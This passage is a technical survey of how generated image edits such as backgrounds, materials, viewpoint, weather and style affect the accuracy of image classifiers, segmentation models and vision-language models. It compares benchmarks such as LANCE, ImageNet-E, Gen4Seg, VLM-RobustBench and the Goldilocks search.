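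Plausible new scenes reduce accuracy less than patterns do. Leinberger put each rendered object into six scenes, including two deserts, a basement and an unfurnished living room. The living room was the hardest. Compared with a plain control scene, it lowered accuracy by 5.0 points for DINOv2-L, a large version of a model trained without labels, and by 11.3 points for ResNet-50. Some new scenes improved accuracy. ResNet-50 recognised 21.9% of the objects in a rocky desert, compared with 18.8% in the control scene.

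In LANCE, by contrast, background edits had the strongest effect of the five categories, followed by style edits. This ranking is by absolute change in the model's confidence, which also counts improvements. Prabhu and colleagues give accuracy only for all edits combined. Top-1 accuracy fell by 4.2 points for ConvNeXt, 5.8 for ResNet-50, 6.4 for ViT-B and 8.0 for CLIP. Top-5 accuracy fell by only 2.6 to 3.6 points, so in many of the new failures the right class was still among the model's five best guesses.

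The losses depended on which words in the caption changed. When the simpler version of LANCE replaced a random word, ResNet-50 lost 1.0 point and ConvNeXt gained 0.4, though CLIP still lost 6.1. Many words probably matter little to a classifier, so a test that changes words at random will look easier.

### Classifiers made from image generators

A diffusion model can also classify pictures, without any further training. The program adds noise to a picture and has the model predict that noise several times, each time with a different class name as the caption. It then chooses the class name y that gives the smallest prediction error:

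ŷ = argmin over y of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

z_t is the picture's latent after t rounds of noise, and ε and ε_θ are again the added and the predicted noise. The average is over different noise levels. Fathi and colleagues used 50 levels with Stable Diffusion 2 and compared the results with those of OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP that uses the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

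| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Regenerated from an automatic caption | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

The diffusion classifier lost 14.7 points of accuracy on images with conflicting colours and 19.1 on images with conflicting textures, while OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4. Fathi and colleagues put OpenCLIP's loss at about 2 points in their discussion, but the accuracies they report give these larger figures. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 525 images. With that many images, the margin of error on a 19-point drop is below 5 points, even if the calculation ignores the pairing between original and edited images.

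These edits have no exact control, but backgrounds regenerated from a caption of the original photograph come close. Against this baseline, conflicting texture lowers accuracy by 12.6 points for the diffusion classifier and 4.4 points for OpenCLIP. The diffusion classifier's drop is still almost three times as large, so damage from regenerating the background probably does not explain the difference between the two models.

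Both models did better on images whose backgrounds a generator had redrawn from the class name than on the original photographs. The generator presumably drew surroundings typical of the class, which helped both models identify it. A tester who generates new backgrounds this way would conclude that changing the background is harmless.

The diffusion classifier's weakness comes from adding up errors over the whole picture, including the background. In an invented example, a dog fills 20% of a picture and snow fills the rest. The caption "dog" lowers the average error on the dog by 0.010, while "sled" lowers the average error on the snow by 0.003. "Dog" then reduces the total by 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.0020 and "sled" by 0.8 × 0.003 = 0.0024, so the classifier outputs "sled". Fathi and colleagues found that the background contributed more of the error than the object at every noise level, and that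 conflicting colours or textures increased the background's share.

The same arithmetic gives more weight to large objects than to small ones. In another test, the classifiers chose between a correct caption and one with a single wrong object, for scenes of two to five objects. The diffusion classifier chose correctly 95% of the time when the wrong word concerned the largest object, but only 59% of the time when it concerned a smaller one, not far above the 50% expected by chance. OpenCLIP fell from almost 100% to 77%. Word order also differed between the two conditions, but the error measurements suggested that object area was the main cause.

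Fathi and colleagues found the same tendencies in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. The weakness may also extend beyond backgrounds. Dünkel and colleagues tested another diffusion classifier on about 12,000 of their snow and cartoon images. It lost 10.6 points on average, while an ordinary vision transformer lost 7.

### Size, position and orientation

Shrinking an animal from 10% of the picture to 5% roughly triples ResNet-50's accuracy loss, from 7.3 points to 21.3. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, an animal at 5% covers about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50-by-50 square. Li and colleagues report that people still recognise these animals.

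The shortage of pixels probably explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues tested a very large convolutional network, EfficientNet-L2, with inputs 475 and 800 pixels wide. The wider input gives a small animal almost three times as many pixels, but the loss from shrinking the animal fell only from 5.5 points to 5.0. When the animal is small, the background also fills 95% of the picture. ResNet-50's heat maps often moved off the animal when it shrank, and in one case the model classified the image as "nail". Shrinking the animal is therefore partly a background edit, even though the scene itself hardly changes.

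The process of cutting out the animal and blending it back in does not seem to account for much of the loss. Animals enlarged to fill the frame go through the same process, and ResNet-50 lost only 2.7 points on them. (This is not a strict control, because enlarging an animal may make it easier to recognise and so hide some of the damage.)

A random position lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 5.2 points once the loss from small size is subtracted. The same subtraction may be wrong for rotation, because Li and colleagues show rotated animals both at ordinary size and at 5% of the picture, and don't make clear which kind the 25.1-point loss refers to.

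Results for other models suggest that the rotated animals were larger than 5%. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, lost 23.3 points on animals at 5% but only 19.1 on rotated ones, and CLIP lost 25.3 and 21.6 respectively. If the rotated animals had also been at 5%, these results would mean that rotation made them easier to recognise, which seems unlikely. Rotation itself therefore probably caused most of ResNet-50's 25.1-point loss, which would make it far more damaging than a change of position.

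Tilting a cut-out of an animal doesn't show its other sides, so Leinberger used rendered objects to test new camera positions. The control image shows each object from the front, in its original material, in a plain scene with natural light and no fog. For each factor, the table compares the percent accuracy in the control with that in the alternative with the lowest accuracy.

| Factor | DINOv2-L, control | DINOv2-L, worst alternative | ResNet-50, control | ResNet-50, worst alternative |
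|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 43.8 | 18.1 (from above) | 18.6 | 1.9 (from above) |
| Material | 43.8 | 22.5 (glass) | 18.8 | 3.1 (glass or camouflage) |
| Background | 43.8 | 38.8 (living room) | 18.8 | 7.5 (living room) |
| Light | 43.8 | 45.0 (red) | 18.8 | 10.0 (red) |
| Fog | 43.8 | 45.6 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

When the view was from above, DINOv2-L lost more than half of its correct answers and ResNet-50 lost about nine tenths. The back view was also hard for DINOv2-L, at 28.1%. Ruiz and colleagues had found a similar weakness to overhead views using a rendered kitchen.

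Accuracy in the control is low partly because ImageNet's classes are narrow. For example, a model may call a plastic airliner a "projectile", which counts as wrong even though it seems to have recognised the general shape. Leinberger therefore also scored the models on broad categories such as "airplane" and "chair". On these, DINOv2-L scored 59.7% in the control and 25.5% from above, so the view from above must make an object's broad category harder to identify, as well as its narrow class.

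### Weather and lighting

Dünkel and colleagues used sliders to vary the amount of generated snow in pictures, and found that classifiers fail gradually as the snow deepens. Light snow may only whiten the ground, but each further increase hides a little more of an animal in the picture. The depth at which the model stops recognising the animal varies from picture to picture.

Dünkel and colleagues used OOD-CV to compare generated weather with real weather. OOD-CV contains real photographs of ten kinds of object, sorted by the condition that makes them unusual. They trained a ResNet-50 on its training images and tested it on matching slider images. Accuracy stayed around 95% up to a slider scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2. Fog then reduced accuracy the most, perhaps because dense fog hides the object, whereas rain and snow mostly add marks over it.

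The same model did worse on the real OOD-CV photographs of bad weather than on any of the generated images. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, size and noise. Their analysis supports this, but the generated weather may also have been too mild or too tidy. Either way, the drop in accuracy on slider images does not reliably predict the drop in real bad weather.

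In Leinberger's rendered scenes, accuracy instead rose slightly with fog. DINOv2-L gave three more correct answers in 160 (1.9 points), ResNet-50 gave one more, and DINOv3-L, from the next generation, gave seven more. These gains are too small to show that fog helps, but this particular fog seems unlikely to do serious harm. Fog in a game engine usually thickens with distance, so it may have obscured the background more than the object in front of it.

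Coloured light made little difference to the strongest models. DINOv2-L scored higher under every other lighting condition than under natural light, including 48.1% in near-darkness. ResNet-50 also did best in near-darkness, at 21.3%, but its accuracy fell to 10.0% under red light. The control scene was evidently not especially easy, and a model may not do best in an unedited setting.

Vendrow and colleagues generated images of objects in bright sunlight, at dusk, at night and under studio lighting. Averaged over many ImageNet models, studio lighting lowered accuracy about as much as putting the object in water. Models that were more accurate on unchanged images were also more accurate on objects in water, but their advantage was much smaller under studio lighting.

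### Style, material and colour

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models fail abruptly under cartoon style because they start to answer "comic book". If so, the failure has as much to do with ImageNet's list of classes as with the models' ability to recognise a drawn dog. A tester can check this by counting how many of the new wrong answers name the medium. A high share would mean that the edited pictures fit two labels but the test accepts only one.

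The same explanation does not cover every style failure. When LANCE turned a photograph of a howler monkey into a sculpture, ResNet-50 classified it as "chimpanzee", the wrong animal rather than the name of a medium.

Prabhu and colleagues first noticed that ResNet-50 was sensitive to paintings of sunglasses, then turned photographs from all 15 LANCE classes into paintings to test whether the weakness was general. Accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player", with large drops in classes including "balance beam" and "hockey puck". This is a good way to follow up a finding from one class, though each class has at most 50 original photographs.

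Styles also differ greatly in how much they lower accuracy. Vendrow and colleagues tested 23 changes and plotted pencil sketches and embroidery separately because these two lowered accuracy much more than the rest, which included oil paintings. Oil paintings probably lower accuracy less because they keep most of an object's colours and shading, whereas a black-and-white sketch removes the colours and much of the surface texture, and embroidery replaces the surface with thread.

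The effect of changing an object's material varies by a similar amount. DINOv2-L lost only 1.9 points on objects rendered in wood, compared with 16.3 for titanium and 21.3 for glass. Glass is a severe change because it lets the background show through the object and replaces its surface with reflections.

Leinberger also rendered the objects in nine colours of plain plastic. Colour barely affected DINOv2-L's accuracy, which ranged from 29.7% for white to 31.8% for red. ResNet-50 did best on black, at 15.3%, and scored between 8.9% and 11.3% on the other colours.

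DINOv2-L scored 48.1% on the same objects in their original materials and 30.7% in plastic, and Leinberger attributes the difference of about 17 points to the loss of surface texture. That comparison is probably unfair. The percentages for original materials are all consistent with a single set of 160 images, which suggests one camera position, whereas those for plastic require a larger set and seem to average over all five positions, including the view from above. DINOv2-L's average over the five positions in the main dataset, with original materials, was 32.6%. If this figure and the 30.7% for plastic cover the same positions, losing the texture lowered the model's score by about two points, and the camera position accounts for most of the remaining difference.

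### Other objects in the scene

The largest drop in any of these tests came from removing something that the label doesn't mention. Vendrow and colleagues tested how well a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognises plates on grass. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for a plate in the grass, the classifier's accuracy on the resulting images was only 2%, so grass appeared to hurt it severely.

But those plates were almost all empty, so Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion to generate plates like ImageNet's, which usually hold food. Accuracy was 90% on the unedited plates, 75% when they were on grass and 6% when they were empty. Tests on real photographs of plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, confirmed that emptiness was the problem, apparently because the model had learned to recognise the food more than the plate.

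A plate of blueberries and a stage without an audience also caused large drops. People would keep the original label in all these cases. A tester who only adds things to pictures will miss such failures.

LANCE finds such dependencies without requiring a person to guess which object matters. For each class, it groups similar edits by the CLIP vectors of the changed words, then ranks the groups by how much they change the model's confidence. Prabhu and colleagues used this ranking to find that ResNet-50's confidence in "seat belt" depended strongly on the type of vehicle, although the vehicle was barely visible in the pictures. For "howler monkey", background colour mattered most.

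Two classes, "ski" and "swimming cap", were especially hard for all the tested models after editing. Both objects usually appear in scenes of a particular activity, so a model can score well on ordinary photographs by recognising the slope or the pool. In one example, ResNet-50 became much less confident that a picture showed a balance beam after LANCE added a coach doing a handstand, but a single picture does not establish a general weakness.

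### Why the rankings disagree

Background edits hurt classifiers most in LANCE, but Leinberger finds that changes to camera position and material hurt them much more than background changes do. In *ImageNet-E*, an ordinary new background does less harm than making the animal smaller. These results are compatible because the same words refer to different edits in different tests.

| Test | What "background" means |
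|---|---|
| Prabhu and colleagues | A different place or different weather |
| Li and colleagues | A plainer or busier texture, an adversarial background, or the background of another picture |
| Vendrow and colleagues | A place, such as a beach or a forest |
| Leinberger | One of six 3D scenes |
| Fathi and colleagues | New surroundings for the same object, some with conflicting colours or textures |

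Papers still label edits differently. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) has a category called "context", which covers setting, surroundings, weather and time of day. Its "subject" edits add another object to the scene, whereas subject edits in LANCE replace an object already in the caption.

Which of two edits does more harm can depend on the classes tested. For plates, grass caused a 15-point drop and removing food caused an 84-point drop. If we added nine classes for which grass also caused a 15-point drop but removing food had no effect, the average drop across the ten classes would still be 15 points for grass, but only 8.4 for removing food.

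Prabhu and colleagues took their 15 classes from Hard ImageNet, a set of classes where models are known to rely on context. Background edits should therefore have a strong effect on these classes, and the effect may be weaker for ImageNet as a whole. Li and colleagues, in contrast, chose animals because their backgrounds are less cluttered.

Which edit hurts most depends just as much on how strong each edit is. In *ImageNet-E*, a busier background lowers ResNet-50's accuracy more than shrinking the animal to 10% of the picture does, but less than shrinking it to 5%.

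Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Leinberger ranks the factors by the gap between a model's best and worst setting. By that measure, light has an effect of 4.4 points on DINOv2-L, even though every alternative light raised its accuracy. The gap also tends to grow with the number of settings. If a factor had no effect and the samples were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.1 standard errors with two settings and 2.5 with six. Fog has two settings and light has six, so their gaps are not directly comparable. Camera position and material lead by enough that this hardly affects their top rankings.

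Filtering can also distort a ranking. Vendrow and colleagues discarded generated images in which CLIP did not detect both the object and the requested change. About 80% of the images with grass passed, but only 33% of the embroideries and 30% of the images with an added person. The researchers then left out any class with fewer than five remaining images and compared each edit with unedited images of the same classes. That comparison is fair for one edit at a time, but the figures for grass and embroidery come from different mixtures of classes. The embroideries that passed are probably also easier to classify, so the true effect of embroidery may be larger than reported.

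Finally, a model's starting accuracy limits how far it can fall. ResNet-50 starts at 92.7% on the *ImageNet-E* photographs and at 18.8% on Leinberger's control images. A 15.6-point drop on glass in Leinberger's images therefore leaves it right only about 3% of the time, while a 21.3-point drop on small animals in *ImageNet-E* leaves it right 71% of the time.

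## Edits in segmentation and in vision-language models

An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so "golden retriever" stays correct if a tester moves the dog across the frame. Edits more easily make the labels for other tasks wrong. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, so shifting the dog's outline by a few pixels makes part of the label wrong. A vision-language model answers questions about an image, and an edit can change the correct answer to some questions but not others.

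### Reusing the outlines

Outlining every object by hand is expensive, so testers want to reuse the outlines of existing photographs. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) built Gen4Seg, a pipeline that changes an object's colour or material, or the weather or style of the whole picture, and aims to leave every outline in place.

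Like LANCE, Gen4Seg rewrites the photograph's caption and regenerates the picture to match. However, the word "blue" in "a blue bus" may also act on the road beside the bus. To prevent this, the program calculates s, the edited words' share of the network's attention, averaged over the object's pixels. It then adjusts the latent to reduce

L = (1 − s)²

and repeats this at each step until L is at most 0.2, which requires the edited words to take at least 55% of the attention inside the object. Outside the object, it restores the original latent. ControlNet, an add-on that steers a diffusion model with a second image, uses the label map to hold the generator to the outlines. On a measure of structural change within the object, material edits scored 0.004 with this method and 0.038 with prompt-to-prompt editing, the technique in LANCE.

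Size and position edits change the object's outline, so the program applies the same transformation to the object and its label. It then inpaints only the area the object no longer covers. Li and colleagues' method for *ImageNet-E* instead erases the whole animal first, so it has to inpaint a larger area.

An automatic filter removes poor images, and a second filter excludes individual pixels from the scoring. The second filter excludes a pixel if a segmentation model's loss there is more than double, or less than half, the average for that class. It is meant to remove artefacts, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that good edits can also cause high losses. The pixel filter therefore probably makes some drops in performance look smaller than they are. People then select the best images by hand.

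The two resulting test sets are Pascal-EA and COCO-EA. Pascal-EA comes from Pascal VOC, which labels 20 kinds of object, and has 805 images for appearance edits and 848 for size and position edits. COCO-EA comes from COCO-Stuff, which also labels surroundings such as grass, and has 2,879 images for appearance edits and 3,034 for size and position edits.

### Which edits hurt segmentation

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions by the number in either. The mean over classes is the mIoU. The table gives the average mIoU of 13 models, in percent, with the drop from the control edits in brackets.

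| Images | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Control edit | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Colour | 80.5 (2.7) | 41.9 (2.0) |
| Weather | 79.6 (3.6) | 37.5 (6.4) |
| Style | 76.2 (7.0) | 35.6 (8.3) |
| Material | 60.0 (23.2) | 39.2 (4.7) |

Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are most vulnerable to material edits. This is true on Pascal-EA, but on COCO-EA style edits lower the scores of all 13 models more than material edits do. The scoring may explain the difference. A material edit changes one object, and much of the COCO-EA score comes from classes that the edit does not change, whereas a style edit changes every pixel.

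Disputed labels may also explain part of the large drop on Pascal-EA. The instructions for rewriting captions give "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example of changing the material of "a cat", and one edited caption turns an airplane into "a wooden airplane model". A person might reasonably refuse to label these as a cat and an airplane.

Eight of the models are closed-set, meaning they recognise only a fixed list of classes. The other five are open-vocabulary models, which accept class names as text and usually have larger training sets. On Pascal-EA, the open-vocabulary models lost 17 points on average when materials were changed, compared with 30 for the four convolutional networks.

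Open-vocabulary models lose this advantage when objects shrink or move. On COCO-EA, they keep 90 to 92% of their original mIoU, and the closed-set models keep 89 to 94%. SEEM, an open-vocabulary model, falls from 27.4% to 24.9% under the larger change of position, while the older DeepLabV3+ falls from 22.1% to 20.8%. SEEM is still more accurate after the edit, but it loses a larger share of its score.

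These edits are too mild to separate the models well. At a size reduction of 0.2 (apparently the fraction taken off the object's dimensions), average mIoU on Pascal-EA falls by only 1.5 points. That drop is measured from the original photographs, with no control for the inpainting. For the appearance edits, the control alone lowered mIoU by 1.2 points.

Yin and colleagues also tested five of the models on stronger reductions in object size. On Pascal-EA, their average score was 74.1% on the originals, 71.4% at a reduction of 0.4, 36.0% at 0.6 and 16.5% at 0.8. Making an object much smaller therefore lowers scores more than changing its material. The open-vocabulary models again have no consistent advantage. At these strengths, they keep the largest share of their score on Pascal-EA, but DeepLabV3+ keeps the largest share on COCO-EA.

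The same boundary error also lowers IoU more on small objects. Suppose a model draws every outline two pixels too far out on each side. For a square object 200 pixels across, the IoU is 200²/204², or 96%. If the object shrinks to 80 pixels, the IoU is 80²/84², or 91%. This effect could explain about 5 points of the 38-point drop at 0.6, so most of the drop must have another cause.

### Edits that change the right answer

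For a photograph of a red mug to the left of a laptop, whether an edit preserves the label depends on what the tester asks.

| Edit | "What is next to the laptop?" | "What colour is the mug?" | "Is the mug left of the laptop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the mug blue | Same answer | New answer | Same answer |
| Mirror the picture | Same answer | Same answer | New answer |
| Replace the laptop with a book | Question no longer fits | Same answer | Question no longer fits |
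| Dim the light | Same answer | Same, unless it is too dark to tell | Same answer |

After editing an image, a tester can keep only the questions whose answers stay the same, or can also write new answers for the others. A model that ignores the picture and answers from habit will give the same answer after the edit, so it fails only when the edit changes the correct answer. Wang and colleagues chose edits that do change it, such as giving a peacock three legs, which models often still count as two.

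*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on scenes that a robot might encounter. Annotators checked every generated edit and rewrote the question or answer where necessary. For tasks that involve locating an object, they reused the original box or point only if the object had stayed in exactly the same place.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) instead scores every distorted picture against the original answer. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, mirroring lowers the average accuracy of nine models by 6.9 points, from 88.2%. If mirroring changed the right answer to 7.8% of the questions, and the models gave the new answers, that alone would produce the whole drop.

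Inverting the colours lowers the score by 10.1 points, and changes to the correct answers are a less likely explanation here. Swapping the red, green and blue channels also changes most colours, and therefore many correct answers about colour, but lowers the score by only 3.2 points. So changes to the correct answers probably account for no more than about a third of the effect of inversion.

### Which changes hurt vision-language models

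The main tests make their changes in different ways, and only some of them use a generator.

| Test | How the picture changes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (V2R-Bench) | Programs change position, scale and orientation; a diffusion model helps to fill in surroundings | 21, up to GPT-4o |
| Saxena and colleagues (*VLM-RobustBench*) | Programs apply 49 distortions, with no generator | 11 open-weight models |
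| Wu and colleagues (*RoboStressBench*) | Generative editors made 36% of the examples; the rest are existing or new images of difficult conditions | 16, up to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | A generative editor changes the property in the question | Five open-weight families |

Saxena and colleagues applied 42 of their distortions at three strengths and the other seven, such as flips, at one, for a total of 133 settings. Distortions that disturb the spatial structure did the most harm on MMBench. A strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture, lowered scores by 25 points on average, and turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL families by less than one point. Upsampling caused the largest loss, 31 points. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so the exact settings are worth checking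 before relying on that figure.

How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Light glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by 1.6. In the Qwen and InternVL families, glass blur also lowered accuracy less at each higher strength. The models may really respond this way, but such a consistent reversal could also mean that the "low" setting is the harshest of the three.

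A small drop can also mean that the questions hardly require the picture. Saxena and colleagues measure this by removing the picture altogether:

visual gain = accuracy with the picture − accuracy without it

relative corruption error = accuracy drop / visual gain

Including the pictures raises accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them. Even removing the pictures lowers its accuracy by only about 7 points, and distorting them slightly raised its accuracy on average. We can therefore learn little from that result about how well the model sees, and testers should run the same no-picture check before calling any vision-language model robust.

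Letting a model reason before it answers did not make it more robust. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version, but it lost 3.8 points under the average distortion, while the ordinary version lost about 0.5. The reasoning version probably relies more on the pictures, so distorting them lowers its score more.

Earlier models already had trouble with simple changes of layout. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to name an object from 90 classes or to give the direction of an arrow from eight choices. GPT-4o did best overall, but it named only 27 to 32% of the objects and 70 to 80% of the directions correctly, depending on what varied. For the LLaVA model they studied most closely, accuracy fell as the object shrank and levelled off near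 its minimum once the object filled a hundredth of the picture. In a separate comparison, all seven models did better near the edges of the picture than in the middle. Llama 3.2 11B, for instance, read 35.9% of the arrows correctly near the edges and 27.2% in the middle.

Their robustness score rewards consistency, so a model can score high by giving the same wrong answer everywhere. Phi-3-Vision named the object correctly only 1.5% of the time across positions, yet scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness. The accuracies for orientation and context are identical to the decimal for 13 of the 21 models, on both tasks. Different pictures are very unlikely to produce such matches, so the table cannot be used to compare those two categories.

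Wu and colleagues group difficult conditions by material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry (including clutter and objects that hide one another). They compare open-weight models on the same scenes before and after generative edits.

| Model family | Before the edit | After the edit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 15.5 |
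| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0.1 |

Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 appear robust only because their accuracy was already low before the edits. Qwen3.6 lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate family after the edits.

For closed models, the full test set has only overall scores, with no before-and-after comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, behind 58.1% for the best open-weight model. These scores probably understate the closed models' ability. Answers were limited to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for reasoning. About 61% of the examples also ask the model to locate something, and a box counts as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.95. A box of exactly the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by 3% of its width, which gives an IoU of 0.94. GPT-5.5 got 80.3% of the boxes right at a threshold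 of 0.5 but only 15.0% at 0.95. On multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, it also scored 80.3%, the highest of all 16 models.

With such a strict threshold, the edits themselves can introduce scoring errors. If an editor shifts an object by 3% of its width and the annotators miss the shift, a correct box is scored as wrong.

The harm also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was usually lowest with difficult geometry when models had to locate things or judge spatial relations. On planning questions, several models did worse with difficult materials or viewpoints. These comparisons use different pictures for each condition, so they show where models do badly but not how much each condition lowers accuracy.

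A later version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including the closed GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same general conclusions. None of these tests includes a closed model newer than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1, which their developers have since replaced, so the results cannot establish how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to edited images.

### Whether models fail to see or fail to look

In most vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector translates them into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates the answer. An error can start at any of these stages.

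Fan and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, to find the weak stage. If a probe can predict an arrow's direction from the vectors at a given stage, the information is present there. They found large losses at the connector in several models and concluded that poor alignment between pictures and language was the main bottleneck. But the models' answers do not fit that explanation well. The table gives accuracy on arrow directions, with the answers taken from the test that varied position.

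| Model | Probe before the connector | Probe after the connector | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.6% | 11.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 98.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% | 40.2% |

The three models answer almost equally well, although the probe finds nearly everything after the connector in two of them and nothing better than chance in LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 must still receive some information about direction, in a form that a simple probe cannot read. In the other two, the language model seems to receive the direction and then fail to use it. (This assumes that the pictures for the probes and the questions were about equally hard.)

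A vision-language model may neglect the picture because it is already biased toward a certain answer. When Fan and colleagues showed such models images of deliberately misspelled words, the models tended to report the correct spelling. Language models given the same task as text did better, so the bias seems to override the evidence more easily when the evidence comes from a picture.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by putting examples in the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog labeled with the correct number of legs. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to detect legs, but they can make clear that the task is to count the legs in the picture. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on pictures that contradicted expectations and 2.9 on pictures that matched them. Many of its errors therefore came from expectations that overrode what it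 could detect in the picture.

They also blocked the parts of the picture that the model internally represented as, for instance, "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less, which suggests that recognising the animal biased the model towards the usual number of legs.

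The counting results also limit this explanation. The examples lowered the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on animals with the usual number of legs by 6.3 points, so part of the gain on unusual animals may come from the model being more likely to give unusual answers. The gains were also smaller for animals with four or five legs. When the pictures contained 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which a model has no expected count, examples did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The models seem unable to count larger numbers of objects.

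## Searching for the hardest edits

Most of the tests so far use edits chosen in advance and average the results. A tester can instead try many edits of each picture and keep only the one on which a model does worst. This search can find failures that don't show up in an average. It also tends to pick out pictures with wrong labels.

### Averages and worst cases

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for the same ResNet-50. They rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 24 pixels.

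| How the tester chooses the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No edit | 76.0% |
| One random edit | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random edits | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 edits on a regular grid | 31.4% |

Average accuracy is the probability that the model is right after a random edit to a random photograph. Worst-case accuracy is the share of photographs the model gets right under every edit tried. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) draws the same distinction for random noise. It treats average-case robustness as a probability p, while adversarial robustness depends only on whether p is below 1.

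The average error rate on sampled edits estimates how often a model will fail in use, provided those edits resemble the conditions there. A search shows whether a damaging edit exists and what it looks like. It is more useful when someone may try to make the model fail, when a single failure would be very serious, or when a developer wants to find faults to fix.

The result of a search also depends on how long it runs. Take a model that fails on a random 2% of the edits of every photograph. Its average accuracy is 98%, but its accuracy is 82% on the worst of 10 edits and 13% on the worst of 100. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the number of tries. (The failures that Engstrom and colleagues found were much less evenly spread. If they had been independent, only 0.634¹⁰, or about 1%, of the photographs would have survived ten tries.)

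*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that worst-case robustness makes more sense for a single input than for a whole classifier, which would have to withstand every change to every input. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose training models to withstand most changes rather than all. A tester could similarly report the share of photographs for which a model correctly classifies at least 95% of the edited versions, though this requires dozens of edits per photograph.

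### How the Goldilocks search works

In November 2026, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale described an automatic search in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*. They wanted changes larger than an adversarial perturbation but smaller than a change of medium, such as from photograph to sketch. For a photograph labelled "dragonfly", the search runs as follows:

1. It starts from the caption "a photo of a dragonfly".
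2. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, writes ten new versions. Each changes one of three axes: the subject (another thing in the scene), an adjective (a property of the dragonfly) or the context (the setting, weather or time of day). The word "dragonfly" has to stay.
3. A filter discards captions that read unnaturally.
4. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, generates one picture from each remaining caption.
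5. An object detector, OWL-ViT, looks for a dragonfly, and the program discards any picture in which it finds none.
6. A ResNet-50 classifies the remaining pictures. It serves as the surrogate model, which means that its errors decide which picture is hardest. The program selects the picture with the highest loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the ResNet-50 gives to "dragonfly".
7. The caption of that picture becomes the starting point for another round, in which GPT-6 Luna has to keep the earlier edits and add a new one.

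The search runs for three rounds, which the researchers call depths. In their example, the first round puts a blurred pond behind the dragonfly, the second adds tiny planets orbiting it, and the third adds a porcelain teacup for it to perch on.

The filter in the third step uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

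The search discards captions with a perplexity of 80 or more, as measured by Llama 3.1-8B. A perplexity of 80 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 80 equally likely next words. This filter catches garbled captions, but it can pass a fluent description of a scene that no camera will ever record, as it did with the dragonfly and its planets. In practice, then, the "worst plausible edit" is the worst one with a fluent caption, even if the scene is implausible.

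The classification tests use only the label of the source photograph. The dragonfly's pose, size and surroundings are all new, so a tester can't compare each picture with its original, as the paired tests described earlier allow. But the method is faster, taking 1.68 minutes of GPU time per image for three rounds, compared with 19.35 minutes for a single round of LANCE.

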